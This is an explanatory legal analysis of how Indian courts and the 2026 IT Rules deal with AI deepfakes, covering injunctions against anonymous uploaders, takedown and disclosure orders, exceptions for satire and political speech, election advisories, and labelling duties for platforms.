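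To limit the damage from one-sided hearings, the civil procedure code requires a plaintiff who wins an ex parte order to send the papers to the absent defendants. They can ask the judge to lift the order, and the judge should try to decide the matter within thirty days. Justice Singh gave Sharma two weeks to send the papers and set the next hearing before the court for 17 November, more than four months later.

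### Putting a name to the account

An injunction is hard to enforce against a username, so plaintiffs usually ask the court to make platforms disclose what they know about the account's owner. The idea comes from *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), in which the House of Lords held that someone who has innocently become mixed up in another person's wrongdoing must help the victim identify the wrongdoer. Indian courts call the minimum disclosure "basic subscriber information", which generally means the name, email address and phone number the user gave the platform. Plaintiffs often also ask for the IP addresses from which the user logged in.

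How much a platform must reveal depends on the judge. In the Delhi High Court's *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. versus John Doe & Ors* (2025), Justice Amit Bansal told Meta to state on affidavit every available detail about the accounts behind the fake share tips, and to do the same for any further fakes that Warikoo found. In the journalist Sudhir Chaudhary's suit, the Delhi High Court directed platforms to supply subscriber information. According to BananaIP, they also had to preserve the uploaders' account details and metadata, which a platform might otherwise delete along with an account. The judge in Abhishek Sharma's case ordered no disclosure.

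Once the details arrive, the plaintiff files an amended list of parties and the suit continues against the people identified. The Delhi High Court (2025) set out that sequence in a suit by the podcaster Raj Shamani, where the platforms were "proforma" defendants, meaning parties the plaintiff needs in the case but does not accuse. In December 2025 the court told the former cricketer Sunil Gavaskar to add the users concerned to his suit, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi High Court orders takedown of fake Sunil Gavaskar quotes*.

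Subscriber information may still not identify the uploader, because users can register under false names. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and Indian mobile operators often share one address among many customers, so the plaintiff also needs the exact log-in time and then the operator's records. Warikoo's eleven listed posts came from six accounts. All six advertised tips on Indian shares, but two had foreign-sounding personal names and one had a Portuguese title. Fraudsters often hijack or buy old accounts, and if they did so here, Meta's records would lead Warikoo to another victim.

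The schoolteacher in Bhopal may have a better chance than a film star of tracing the uploader. Whoever faked her confession probably knows her, and a spiteful colleague posting from his own phone is much easier to trace than a fraud ring. A disclosure order could help her more than a broad injunction, especially since she has only a year to sue for libel.

### Twenty months in Rajat Sharma's case

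The news anchor Rajat Sharma and his channel, India TV, went to the Delhi High Court in December 2024 over AI-doctored videos that imitated him. The Delhi High Court's *Rajat Sharma & Anr. versus Tamara Doc & Ors* (2024) records that nobody was present for the defendants when Justice Bansal heard the case on 18 December. He barred the defendants from exploiting the anchor's identity through "any existing or future technology" and told Meta to remove what eight defendants had uploaded, according to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Grants Injunction*. The order also covered defendants the plaintiffs discovered later. Meta had to disclose details of the defendants, and two government departments had to help block websites, phone numbers and accounts.

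After new fakes appeared on YouTube, the plaintiffs added four channels to the suit. On 7 November 2025 Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora (2025), in *Rajat Sharma & Anr vs Tamara Doc & Ors*, ordered Google to act against two of them. Google had 36 hours to remove the two channels and a week to hand over subscriber details, contact information and monetisation data, according to The Week's *Take down YouTube channels hosting deepfake videos of Rajat Sharma* (2025). The monetisation data could be the most useful of these, because it could show whom YouTube pays if a channel earns advertising money.

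The anchor's lawyers had asked for the removal of both channels, not just individual videos, because the channels were mainly about him. BestMediaInfo's *Delhi HC orders removal of two YouTube channels hosting deepfake videos* reported that the channels also impersonated other journalists. Removing a whole channel saves the victim from listing every video, but it also takes down any genuine material on it. Removal can also make it harder to summon the owner. If the plaintiff has no address for the owner except the channel, the court needs Google to disclose the owner's details before it can send a summons.

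At the same hearing the court complained that people should not have to sue to get deepfakes removed, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi High Court says users shouldn't have to approach courts over deepfakes* (2025). The anchor's suit ran for another nine months. The remaining defendants had received their summonses but filed no written statement answering the claim. Defendants in a commercial suit have thirty days to file one, which the court can extend to 120. In July 2026 a joint registrar, a court official who manages cases between hearings, ended their right to file one.

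On 24 August 2026, twenty months after the first order, Justice Jyoti Singh permanently restrained the defendants in an undefended decree. The Supreme Court warned against granting such decrees blindly in *Balraj Taneja v. Sunil Madan* (1999). The judge should still ask whether the facts in the claim, if true, justify the order.

### New copies and new fakes

A takedown order covers the links it lists, and an uploader can post the same video again within minutes. Delhi judges first faced this problem in film piracy cases. In *UTV Software v. 1337x* (2019), Justice Manmohan granted a "dynamic" injunction, which let film companies ask a joint registrar to extend a blocking order to mirror sites without filing a new suit. Outlook Money's *Vivek Oberoi's Personality Rights Protected By Delhi HC In Key Ruling* also describes the injunction Oberoi won in February 2026 as "dynamic".

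That idea is harder to extend to deepfakes. A mirror site carries the same pirated films as a site that a judge has already examined, and an exact re-upload of a fake also repeats content a judge has examined. But a new video of the same actor might be a deepfake, a parody or real footage, and no judge has seen it. The orders have gradually shifted the job of deciding which it is to the platforms.

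| Suit | Date of order | What happens when the plaintiff reports new material |
|---|---|---|
| Ankur Warikoo | May 2025 | Meta removes it within 36 hours; if Meta raises a doubt, he can return to court |
| Sudhir Chaudhary | 2025 | The platforms remove it within 48 hours |
| Rajat Sharma (interim) | November 2025 | Google removes it within 48 hours |
| Rajat Sharma (final) | August 2026 | Meta and Google acknowledge the report within 24 hours and act within a further 36, after judging it themselves |
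| Abhishek Sharma | November 2026 | He goes first to the platform or seller, and to court if it does not act |

The anchor's final order sets the most detailed rule. Thyagarajan reports that Meta and Google must examine each complaint independently under their own policies, and that the anchor can return to court if they fail to act. The time limits can total sixty hours, twelve more than Google had under the interim order, and a fake share tip or communal speech can do most of its harm in that time.

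The change from removing on request to examining the request matters more than the extra hours. Warikoo's order required Meta to act unless it had a doubt. Under the anchor's decree, the platform applies its own policies, which may permit a video that breaches the injunction, such as one that Google classes as satire. The victim then has to persuade a judge, as he would have had to without the decree. But the alternative is to let a plaintiff decide indefinitely what platforms must remove, and Oberoi's list shows why a judge might not want that.

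How well a platform-first rule works depends on how platforms treat complaints. Platforms removed several posts after Abhishek Sharma complained and before his hearing, but Warikoo's complaints did not even get every copy of the same video removed. A complainant with a court order can at least point to a deadline set by a judge, which an ordinary user cannot.

### Worldwide blocking

Platforms can block a post in one country while leaving it up elsewhere, a practice called geo-blocking. If a fake is blocked only in India, the victim's relatives in Dubai or London may still be able to watch it, and so may anyone in India who uses a virtual private network to appear to be abroad.

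The leading Indian ruling on worldwide removal is *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), which did not involve AI. Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, complained of a video based on a book about him. The Delhi High Court had already restrained parts of the book. Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to block the video in India but objected to removing it worldwide. Justice Prathiba M. Singh ordered them to remove worldwide any copy uploaded from India. For copies uploaded from abroad, they only had to block access from India.

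She relied on section 79 of the IT Act, under which a platform keeps its protection only if it removes unlawful material from the "computer resource" where it sits. She read that phrase to include the whole network, so a copy that users elsewhere could still open was not properly removed. The platforms mainly objected that speech unlawful in India may be lawful in other countries, and that an Indian judge should not decide what people there can see. If every country's courts did the same, the strictest libel law would apply to everyone.

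That objection is strong for a critical biography and weaker for a deepfake, since few legal systems have much reason to protect a fabricated confession. The distinction between Indian and foreign uploads is less satisfactory, because an uploader in Delhi can make a video appear to come from Singapore, and many scam videos may really come from abroad. Facebook appealed to a division bench, which does not appear to have settled the question. The July order in Abhishek Sharma's case requires the companies to "take down" the links but does not mention territory.

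### How the suits end

Defendants who settle tend to have a business to protect. According to Jha's *Delhi High Court passes permanent injunction in Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights suit*, the suit ended on 5 November 2026 with a decree against eight named defendants, four of whom had settled. Those four had developed a "video call" app in Bachchan's name, published a quiz book with his photograph on it, sold posters of him and registered the web address amitabhbachchan.in. They promised not to use his identity without permission, and bound their heirs and business successors to the same promise. The other four never responded to their summonses.

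Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav also extended the decree to unidentified people, because the suit showed a continuing pattern of anonymous misuse. This is strange for a final judgment, since a decree normally binds only the parties and no one could file a defence for these defendants. In practice, Bachchan would probably use the extended decree by showing it to platforms. The judge also left Bachchan free to bring a fresh suit if new grounds arose.

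In November 2025 the Delhi High Court made permanent its injunction against a YouTube channel that used the news anchor Anjana Om Kashyap's photographs and fabricated clips. The channel's creator was identified and had received a summons but did not appear, according to Chatterjee in *Delhi High Court makes injunction permanent in Anjana Om Kashyap deepfake case*. An order can therefore reach an uploader who never contests the case.

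Plaintiffs also lose interest once the interim order is in place. In July, Justice Bhambhani thought Oberoi appeared to be "evading further participation" after winning his interim order. In October 2026, when Bachchan's suit had been open for nearly four years, the court said he would have to appear himself if he could not settle with every defendant and wanted to continue. The decree followed within a month. A temporary order that lasts for years gives the plaintiff most of what he wanted without the risk that a judge will examine his claim more closely.

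Abhishek Sharma's case moved faster. According to Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language outlet, Justice Kaurav confirmed the July injunction on 23 November 2026 after noting that the disputed material was gone. The cricketer had combined complaints about reputation, privacy, dignity, commercial value and publicity, and the judge declined to treat them as one right, as he had in Kriti Sanon's suit. He pointed out that a fan who buys a T-shirt does not always assume that the player endorses it. He also said that he had not finally decided the merits and that the injunction was not a blanket ban on news, criticism, satire, parody or fan expression. This clarification removes the worst problem with the July wording, under which a match photograph could have been a breach.

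After four and a half months of litigation, the list of parties in the Delhi High Court's judgment still identified the seven Facebook and Instagram accounts only by username. One of the small sellers, a jersey shop in Bhopal, did send lawyers.

### Damages, costs and contempt

Plaintiffs often ask for money, but awards appear to be rare. The former cricketer Gautam Gambhir claimed ₹2.5 crore (25 million rupees) over AI videos, impersonation and merchandise, according to LawChakra's *Delhi High Court Cracks Down on Deepfakes*. The figure may not reflect his losses, since it is not far above the Delhi High Court's ₹2 crore threshold. In March 2026 he obtained an interim restraint, 36-hour takedowns and a promise of subscriber information from Google and Meta, as LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Passes Interim Order Protecting Personality Rights Of Gautam Gambhir* reported. Jha's account of Bachchan's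 decree mentions no payment, even from the defendants who settled.

A plaintiff who wants damages must prove the loss the fake caused, which takes evidence and time, while a permanent injunction against a defendant who does not respond requires little more than the papers already on file. Most anonymous uploaders could not pay much anyway. The loser in an Indian commercial suit should normally pay the winner's legal costs, but the winner cannot collect them from someone known only by a username. The warnings about costs in Chaudhary's order concern parties who unjustifiably refuse to admit documents, which can happen only if a defendant appears.

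Courts usually back an injunction with the threat of contempt. The civil procedure code lets a court seize the property of a person who disobeys an injunction, or detain them in a civil prison for up to three months. None of the AI suits described here has produced a reported contempt finding against an uploader. To make such a finding, a court would need to know who the uploader was and be satisfied that the order had reached them, and a message sent to a deleted account is weak evidence that it did.

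## How do courts separate impersonation from satire, news and political speech?

An injunction against any unauthorised use of a celebrity's face or voice would also stop mimics, cartoonists and news editors if read literally, so judges have recognised exceptions for free speech. Most of the wording of these exceptions comes from two Delhi rulings that did not concern AI.

In the Daler Mehndi dolls case of 2010, Justice Bhat wrote that "caricature, lampooning, parodies and the like" "may not constitute infringement" of the right of publicity. He feared that the public would otherwise lose "an entire genre of expression". The words "may not" are cautious, and he did not need the passage to decide the case, because the dolls were merchandise and he ruled against the sellers.

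Justice Bansal (2023) was firmer in *Digital Collectibles Pte Ltd And Ors. vs Galactus Funware Technology Private Limited*. He held that the law allows people to use a celebrity's name or image for satire, parody, art, scholarship, music, news "and other similar uses", and that free speech under Article 19(1)(a) prevails if it conflicts with the right of publicity. Speakers keep that protection even if they make money, as the defendants did from their cards of cricketers. Using a celebrity's identity is wrongful when it misleads people into thinking that the celebrity endorses a product or is connected with it.

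He reached that view after nine days of argument from both sides, a rival gaming company and an industry association. Hardly any order on AI fakes has followed such a full hearing, though his ruling was also on an interim injunction.

His reasoning about artwork fits AI poorly. He counted it in the defendants' favour that their cards carried artists' drawings instead of photographs, because a California court had protected works that add enough creativity to a celebrity's likeness. Someone who generates a picture of a cricketer with AI could make the same argument, since the picture isn't a photograph either. But a deepfake works only if viewers mistake it for a recording, so his deception test is a better guide for AI fakes.

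### When ridicule counts as damage

Judges in later celebrity cases often asked whether the material was insulting. In Anil Kapoor's case, the court protected satire only until it became "tarnishment". In 2025 Justice Arora restrained memes about the film-maker Karan Johar that contained abusive and profane words, reasoning that they tarnished his goodwill and were "affecting his brand value", according to Bar and Bench. That reasoning is too broad, because any successful joke about a film-maker may affect his brand value.

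SpicyIP's *A Course Correction That Wasn't* (2026) criticises two more orders on this ground. The order for the Telugu actor Vishnu Manchu was in effect a sweeping ban on "memes, criticism, and even trolling". According to the post, the same logic reached caricatures and commentary on the news in a March 2026 suit by Acharya Balkrishna, a business associate of the yoga teacher Ramdev.

Justice Arora took more care in November 2025, when the podcaster Raj Shamani included videos openly labelled as parody in his suit over fake endorsements and deepfakes. In the Delhi High Court's *Raj Shamani and Anr. v. John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2025), she said that parody, satire and criticism belonged in a separate action because their makers would have different defences, and she put off summoning the four parody defendants. Their videos stayed online, but the same order required Google to hand over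 the subscriber details of three of them within 72 hours, before the court had decided whether they had done anything wrong.

In February 2026, platforms made a rare defence of satire before the Delhi High Court in *Swami Ramdev v. John Doe(s) and Ors*. Ramdev and the platforms agreed to remove 28 links, including fake endorsements, but disputed another 32. X's lawyer said that the remaining posts on X were satire and that several responded to Ramdev's own attacks on conventional medicine, which he had called "a stupid and bankrupt science". X also cited a 2026 Madras High Court ruling that refused interim relief because the defendants made no commercial gain.

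Justice Jyoti Singh ordered the removal of 14 of the disputed links and deferred the other 18 to a later hearing. Twelve of the 14 showed Ramdev receiving treatment from doctors, with captions mocking him for selling Ayurvedic remedies but turning to the medicine he disparages, one of which ended with the word "Hypocrisy". The links she left up included news posts with doctored pictures of Ramdev and an electric scooter that he complained was fake.

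This looks backwards, because the scooter posts could mislead a buyer, while the hospital posts were about a public controversy. The hospital posts were fair comment on a real event if the picture was genuine, but if someone fabricated it, the charge of hypocrisy rested on a false fact. Justice Singh gave general reasons about AI and false endorsements and did not decide whether the picture was genuine.

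In August, in the suit by the tutor Alakh Pandey, Justice Bhambhani identified another kind of speech at risk. He wanted to ensure that nobody used personality rights to suppress "information in relation to wrongdoing" (Thapliyal, 2026, *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody*). For example, a student who posts a real clip of a tutor breaking a promise uses the tutor's face and voice without consent, and a parody exception would not protect her because the clip is not humorous.

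### Two members of Parliament, one day apart

Politicians have the weakest claim to protection from mockery, because voters must be free to criticise them. When Raghav Chadha sought an interim order over posts about his move to the BJP, Justice Prasad refused at a hearing on 21 May 2026. He said criticism, satire and cartoons could not be restrained merely because politicians found them unpalatable, according to the Free Press Journal.

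In his written ruling of 1 July in *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors* (2026), Justice Prasad of the Delhi High Court relied on a line of cases going back to an English judge's remark in 1862 that people in public positions "must not be too thin skinned". The Supreme Court adopted the remark in *Kartar Singh v. State of Punjab* (1956), a case about slogans against two Punjab ministers, and advised public men to "ignore such vulgar criticisms and abuses". Justice Prasad quoted that advice but still had the platforms remove six of the 52 items for vulgarity. AI-made obscenity may be worse than a shouted insult, but he did not explain the difference.

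The next day another judge of the same court heard the film actor Ravi Kishan, who is also a BJP member of Parliament. The Delhi High Court's *Ravindra Shukla Alias Ravi Kishan v. Ashok Kumar (John Doe) and Ors* (2026) describes varied complaints. Pornographic sites had used his name as a keyword. Accounts on X and Facebook had attributed political opinions to him that he never expressed. Someone had laid vulgar songs over footage of him with a political leader, which he said made him look like a political middleman. Someone else had dubbed profanities over an interview to portray him as an incompetent representative. An AI video made fun of his diction. He also objected to a radio programme called "What is Love with Kavi Kishan", a pun on his name (*kavi* means poet).

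Lawyers for Meta and Google attended, but nobody represented the people who had made the material. Justice Jyoti Singh restrained them from exploiting the plaintiff's identity for commercial or personal gain. In her view, he could complain of anything that violated his personality rights, and of vulgar or obscene content that tarnished his image. She did not distinguish the porn sites from the joke about his diction, or discuss the exception for parody.

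Chadha and Kishan both sit in Parliament, but the judges treated that fact in opposite ways. Chadha had to tolerate more because of his office, while Justice Singh counted Kishan's work as a politician towards the goodwill that the injunction protected. The type of claim probably explains much of the difference, because Chadha had dropped his personality-rights claim and argued defamation, which required the judge to consider falsity and public debate. But an MP's critics should not have less freedom because he chose a different claim or used to act in films.

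Kangana Ranaut, another actor and BJP member of Parliament, obtained her order in October from Justice Vikas Mahajan. Thapliyal reported that it covered false quotations as well as AI deepfakes. False quotations, which can be made without AI, are among the easiest fakes to justify removing, because Ranaut's opponents can call her views foolish in their own names, and an invented remark adds only the reader's mistaken belief that she made it.

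### Pictures made out of devotion

In February 2026 Aniruddha Joshi, a Mumbai doctor and spiritual leader whose followers call him Aniruddha Bapu, sued over images that praised him. Some devotees had used AI to show him as a god or alongside Hindu deities, which he said contradicted his teaching. "I am not a god," his lawyer told the court, according to Legal Era's *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights of Spiritual Leader Aniruddha Bapu* (2026). Justice Gedela called the case "a very surprising suit" and doubted whether Delhi was the right place for it, since Joshi and most of his followers are in Maharashtra.

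Joshi sued over both the devotional pictures and deepfake sermons in his voice. Viewers had replied to the sermons with thanks and requests for further instructions, so they were plainly deceived about what he teaches. Few people who saw a picture of him beside a god would have thought it showed a real event, although some might have concluded that he claimed to be divine.

In *Dr Aniruddha Dhairyadhar Joshi v. John Does Ashok Kumars and Ors* (2026), Meta's lawyer argued before the Delhi High Court that none of the material infringed Joshi's rights and that devotees were expressing their faith. At the hearing, Justice Gedela said of the devotees' motives, "Somebody may be doing it out of devotion. But then he doesn't want it." He left Meta's argument for the final hearing but granted the injunction. He gave Google, Meta and X 48 hours to remove listed content after a complaint, and three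 weeks to disclose names, addresses and phone numbers connected with infringing deepfakes uploaded from India.

That makes consent the only test, which cannot work for religious speech. Believers disagree with their teachers about whether the teachers are divine, and a follower who sincerely thinks Joshi is divine is expressing a belief about him. Deception alone would have been enough reason to take the sermons down.

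### Elections

On 2 May 2024, the Delhi High Court declined to issue its own directions on deepfakes and asked the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, to answer a lawyers' group that wanted action. Four days later, after two of the seven phases of voting in that year's general election, the commission issued its first advisory to parties on deepfakes. It told them to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning of them and to warn the party member responsible.

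The Election Commission asked parties to label AI content in January 2025, before the Delhi assembly election, and tightened the request that October, before the vote in Bihar. The October advisory asked for a label covering at least a tenth of the visible area, or the first tenth of an audio clip, and for the name of whoever made the material. It also told parties to keep records of their AI content and not to misrepresent anyone's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that could mislead voters.

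No statute makes it an offence to ignore an Election Commission advisory. The commission relies on Article 324 of the Constitution, which puts it in charge of elections, and on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that Parliament never enacted. Its strongest sanction comes from a 1968 order on election symbols, which lets it suspend or withdraw recognition of a party that defies the code or the commission's lawful directions. The party could then lose the symbol that many voters look for on the ballot. The commission does not appear to have used this power over a deepfake.

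Candidates face a more serious risk under the Representation of the People Act, 1951. A winner can lose the seat if the winner or their agent published a statement about a rival's personal character or conduct that they believed to be false and that was likely to harm the rival's chances. A fabricated confession could qualify, but a defeated rival can raise the matter only after the vote.

In practice, officials and judges have mostly ordered posts removed. The day after the first advisory, the commission told X to take down an animated video by the BJP's Karnataka branch that accused the Congress of favouring Muslims over disadvantaged castes. The complaint concerned hostility between communities, not impersonation. In September 2025, before the code applied in Bihar, the Patna High Court ordered the Congress to remove an AI video in which Narendra Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream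 for using her name to win votes. Many people thought the video cruel, but it was labelled "AI generated" and presented as a dream, so it is unlikely to have misled voters and would be hard to object to under the advisory the commission issued a month later.

### Deceived about what, and with what harm?

Critics of these orders object mainly that no one is present to invoke the exceptions. A judge who hears only the plaintiff has to identify satire in a list of links without help. Platforms can help, but X defended seven links in Ramdev's case and lost four of them, three of which mocked his treatment by doctors. An uploader with a few hundred followers will seldom hire a lawyer to defend a meme. Government takedown notices against journalists raise a similar problem, and no judge is involved at the start.

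Victims can fairly reply that a fake quotation or speech adds nothing to debate, wastes time on denials and makes voters argue about a position that nobody holds. Waiting for the uploader to appear would also reward uploaders who stay hidden. These arguments are persuasive for Ranaut's quotations and the opinions falsely attributed to Kishan, but they do not justify removing the video about Kishan's diction.

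A judge could handle most of these cases, even at a first hearing, by asking whether an ordinary viewer would be deceived, what they would be deceived about, and what harm would result. The table applies these questions to the disputes above.

| Material | Would viewers be deceived, and about what? | Likely harm | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations falsely attributed to Ranaut | Yes, about her opinions | Voters judge her on words she never said | Restrained them |
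| AI video mocking Kishan's diction | Probably not | Embarrassment | Granted a general injunction without discussing it |
| Satire on Chadha's change of party | Mostly not | Ridicule of a political decision | Left 46 of 52 items online |
| Ramdev with doctors | Only if the picture is fake | A false charge of hypocrisy | Ordered 12 posts down |
| AI sermons in Joshi's voice | Yes, about his teaching | Followers act on invented advice | Ordered removal of listed content |
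| Modi's mother in a dream | No | Distress to the family | Ordered removal |

The deception test has to exclude sexual fakes, which judges can restrain on grounds of privacy and dignity whether or not they deceive anyone. Restraining them suppresses very little political argument. But a swear word should not be enough to remove a cartoon of a minister.

A parody account may label itself clearly, but someone who receives its clip on WhatsApp sees neither the account name nor the caption. Judging the original post by how strangers share it would make satirists responsible for other people's forwards. It seems fairer to judge each post as its own audience saw it, so that the original stays up and a copy stripped of its label comes down. Satirists can help prevent unlabelled copies by putting the label in the video itself.

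The schoolteacher's fake confession fails the test because parents would believe that she took bribes, and she could lose her job. If her pupils instead made an AI video of her as a dancing dragon, nobody would be deceived, and she would have no good claim for impersonation, however much it hurt her. But the pupils could not argue, as Chadha's critics could, that she had chosen public life and must put up with mockery. If the mockery became a campaign, she would have to rely on a privacy claim or on the school to discipline the pupils.

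## What do the IT Rules require of platforms?

The schoolteacher in Bhopal does not need a lawyer to complain to the platform that carries the fake video of her confessing. The IT Rules set a deadline for the platform to respond, and since February 2026 they have also required it to take steps before such a video goes up. The central government makes these rules under the IT Act, so it can change them without a new statute.

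The rules apply to intermediaries, which according to the law firm Freshfields include social networks, telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces. They set no fines, but a platform that breaks them risks losing its safe harbour, the IT Act's protection from liability for what users post.

### From 2021 to the 2025 draft

The original rules of February 2021 required every intermediary to tell users not to post content such as obscene material or posts that impersonate someone, and to appoint a grievance officer to handle complaints. If a person complained about an intimate image of themselves or about impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", the platform had 24 hours to act. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India (the threshold given by Outlook Business), which the rules call significant social media intermediaries,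 also had to employ compliance staff in the country and publish monthly reports.

In October 2022 the government created the Grievance Appellate Committees and gave itself the power to appoint their members. A user has thirty days to appeal against a grievance officer's decision, and the committee should try to rule within another thirty. The committee that called Ankur Warikoo's appeal premature was strictly applying the requirement that an appeal be against a decision. That requirement leaves little help for users whose complaints the platform never properly decides.

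The same amendment removed the words "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list of content that users must not post. The ministry reasoned that courts should decide whether a post is defamatory. This is a sensible limit on private censorship, but it affects how the teacher should word her complaint. Calling the video impersonation gets her the shortest deadline in the rules, while calling it defamatory probably gets her the longest.

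In April 2023 the central government told platforms to make reasonable efforts not to carry information about its business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The two judges who heard the case split in January 2024. That September a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, sided with the judge who wanted to strike the rule down. He held that it went beyond both the IT Act and the grounds on which Article 19(2) allows limits on speech, and that its key words were too vague. The government would also have been judging criticism of itself. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, still runs a fact-checking service, but the rule that would have given its findings legal force has been struck down.

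On 22 October 2025 the ministry narrowed the group of officials who can tell platforms to remove posts. Digital India, a government programme, announced that the change would take effect on 15 November. Under it, a notice must normally come from an official of at least joint secretary rank. If the police send it, the officer must be at least a deputy inspector general. The notice must state its legal basis and identify the exact link. In February 2026 the ministry relaxed the police requirement slightly by letting a force authorise more than one such officer. Other ministries can also send these notices, and in May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification about doing so.

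The ministry published its draft rules on synthetic content on the same October day. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, an analysis on the SpicyIP blog, calls the draft "extraordinarily overbroad" because it could have covered routine editing. The draft also required a label covering a tenth of the image. MeitY (2026) published the final rules in the official gazette on 10 February and brought them into force ten days later. They set no minimum label size, although some accounts say the one-tenth requirement survived. The Election Commission's October 2025 advisory to political parties does ask for a tenth, which may explain some of the confusion.

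### What counts as synthetic

The February rules define synthetically generated information (SGI) as audio or visual content that someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. It must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. The definition does not mention AI, so a skilful manual edit can count. The doctored Amit Shah speech from the 2024 election probably would if someone posted it today.

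The rules' definition does not cover text on its own, so a false quotation typed into a post falls outside it, however convincing it is. But in August the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, listed synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

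The gazette also excludes three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning of the original;
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials, including hypothetical examples, unless it produces a false document or false electronic record;
- use of a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, clarity or translation, without altering any material part of the original.

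The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists blurring faces, cropping and adding subtitles as examples of exempt edits. ThePrint reported that fake certificates and forged identity cards are not exempt. The first exclusion depends on whether an edit changes the meaning, so it would not cover cutting the word "not" from a minister's sentence, however little effort that took.

The definition is least clear about lifelike pictures of absurd events, such as the AI images of Rekha Gupta as a liquor vendor. Because the gazette refers to "a natural person or real-world event", a realistic face alone may meet the definition, and realistic satire would then need a label.

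### Block some fakes, label the rest

A service that may enable people to create, alter, publish or share synthetically generated information (SGI) must block some of it and label the rest. The words "publish" and "share" seem broad enough to cover a social network with no AI tools of its own, although many of the duties make sense only for a service that generates content.

The service must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks any law. According to the gazette, this includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and anything obscene, vulgar or invasive of privacy. It also includes false documents and electronic records, and material that relates to making or obtaining explosives or weapons. The category that matters most for impersonation covers SGI that misrepresents a person's identity, voice,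 conduct or words, or shows an event that did not happen, in a way "likely to deceive".

The teacher's video fits that last category. Nanda objects that the category requires no harm, whereas courts usually look for some harm even in celebrity cases. On this reading, a platform should block a harmless prank that briefly fools people, even though no statute forbids it. The gazette does not exempt parody, art or news either.

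Because the category appears in a list of content that "violates any law", a court could read it more narrowly, to cover deceptive fakes only if they already break some other law. A judge might prefer that reading after the fact-check ruling, because Article 19(2) does not mention deception. The wider reading is still easier to defend than the fact-check rule was, because it protects people from lies about themselves and does not make a government unit the judge of what is false.

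A fake that would otherwise be blocked may be permitted if it is honestly labeled as AI-generated, because the label makes it less likely to deceive. The rules prohibit sexual deepfakes whether or not anyone believes them, so labeling does not make them permissible.

| Material | Is it SGI? | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bribery confession | Yes | Block it as deceptive |
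| Realistic sexual deepfake | Yes | Block it, even with a label |
| The AI film starring Akira Nandan, openly advertised as AI | Yes, if realistic | Probably label it, unless it still deceives viewers or invades his privacy |
| False quotation typed in a post | No | Apply the older rules on impersonation and misinformation |
| AI cartoon of the teacher as a dragon | No | Nothing under the SGI rules |

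Nandan would gain little from the label, because except for intimate images the rules do not ask about consent.

### Labels and hidden data

A visual label must be prominent and clear enough for viewers to immediately identify the content as synthetic. Audio must begin with a spoken or other audible disclosure. The service must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file itself) or use another technical means of recording where the file came from. This data must include a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". The service may not let users remove the label or the data. The ministry's examples of forbidden features are a button that removes the watermark and an option to export without metadata.

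The identifier shows only which service made the file. If the teacher's clip still had its metadata, she would learn which company's tool someone had used, but would then have to persuade the company or a court to reveal the customer. Many messaging apps strip metadata when they compress a video, so a copy from the parents' WhatsApp group may not contain the identifier.

The rules apply only to intermediaries, and it is uncertain whether companies that run AI generators qualify. Nanda points out that the IT Act describes intermediaries as carriers of other people's records. If other courts follow the Calcutta High Court in treating ChatGPT as an originator, a company that operates only a generator could argue that the labelling duty does not bind it, although it would also give up any claim to safe harbour. When someone runs a free model on their own computer, no intermediary is involved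 that could label the output.

In April 2026 the ministry proposed a stricter labelling rule that would replace "prominent visibility" with a clear display "throughout the duration of the content", according to the wording Deccan Chronicle published. ThePrint explained that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. A continuous label would help when someone cuts a short clip from a longer video, though a label in one corner is easy to crop. The new wording covers only visual displays, so a user could still trim the disclosure from the start of a cloned voice note.

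The ministry added this proposal to a wider set of draft amendments from March. It first asked for comments by 14 April (MeitY, 2026) and eventually extended the deadline to 7 May. DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels* reported that digital rights groups were worried about the number of amendments. The ministry does not appear to have adopted the stricter label.

### What large platforms must ask uploaders

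Before publishing an upload, significant social media intermediaries must also ask the user to declare whether it is SGI, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the upload if either the user or the tools identify it as synthetic.

An honest animator will declare that a video is synthetic, but the person who faked the teacher's confession will not. The declaration therefore helps the teacher mainly as evidence, because someone who answered "no" about a video he made himself would find it harder to claim good faith later. Stopping the upload depends on the platform's detection tools.

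The gazette is inconsistent about how well those tools have to work. An explanatory note limits the duty to "reasonable and proportionate technical measures", but also requires them to ensure that no SGI appears without a declaration or label, which no platform could guarantee. The rules treat a platform as having failed if it knowingly permitted or promoted unlawful SGI, or failed to act on it. A court would probably excuse a platform that missed a fake after using decent tools, but not one that ignored a complaint about it.

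The duty is harder to apply to encrypted messaging, where the teacher's video may do most of its damage. WhatsApp cannot read the messages it carries, so it cannot check a video that one parent sends to another. The duty covers information that users display, upload or publish on a platform, and WhatsApp could argue that sending a private message is none of these.

A platform that lets people make SGI must also warn them about the consequences of misusing it. It may remove the material, suspend the account and, "in accordance with applicable law", tell the victim who the user is. Nanda objects that no judge or official checks the complaint before the disclosure, so someone could use a false complaint to unmask and harass a critic. Quick disclosure would help the teacher, but a cautious platform is likely to read "applicable law" as requiring a court order, which would remove most of the risk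 of abuse along with most of the benefit to victims.

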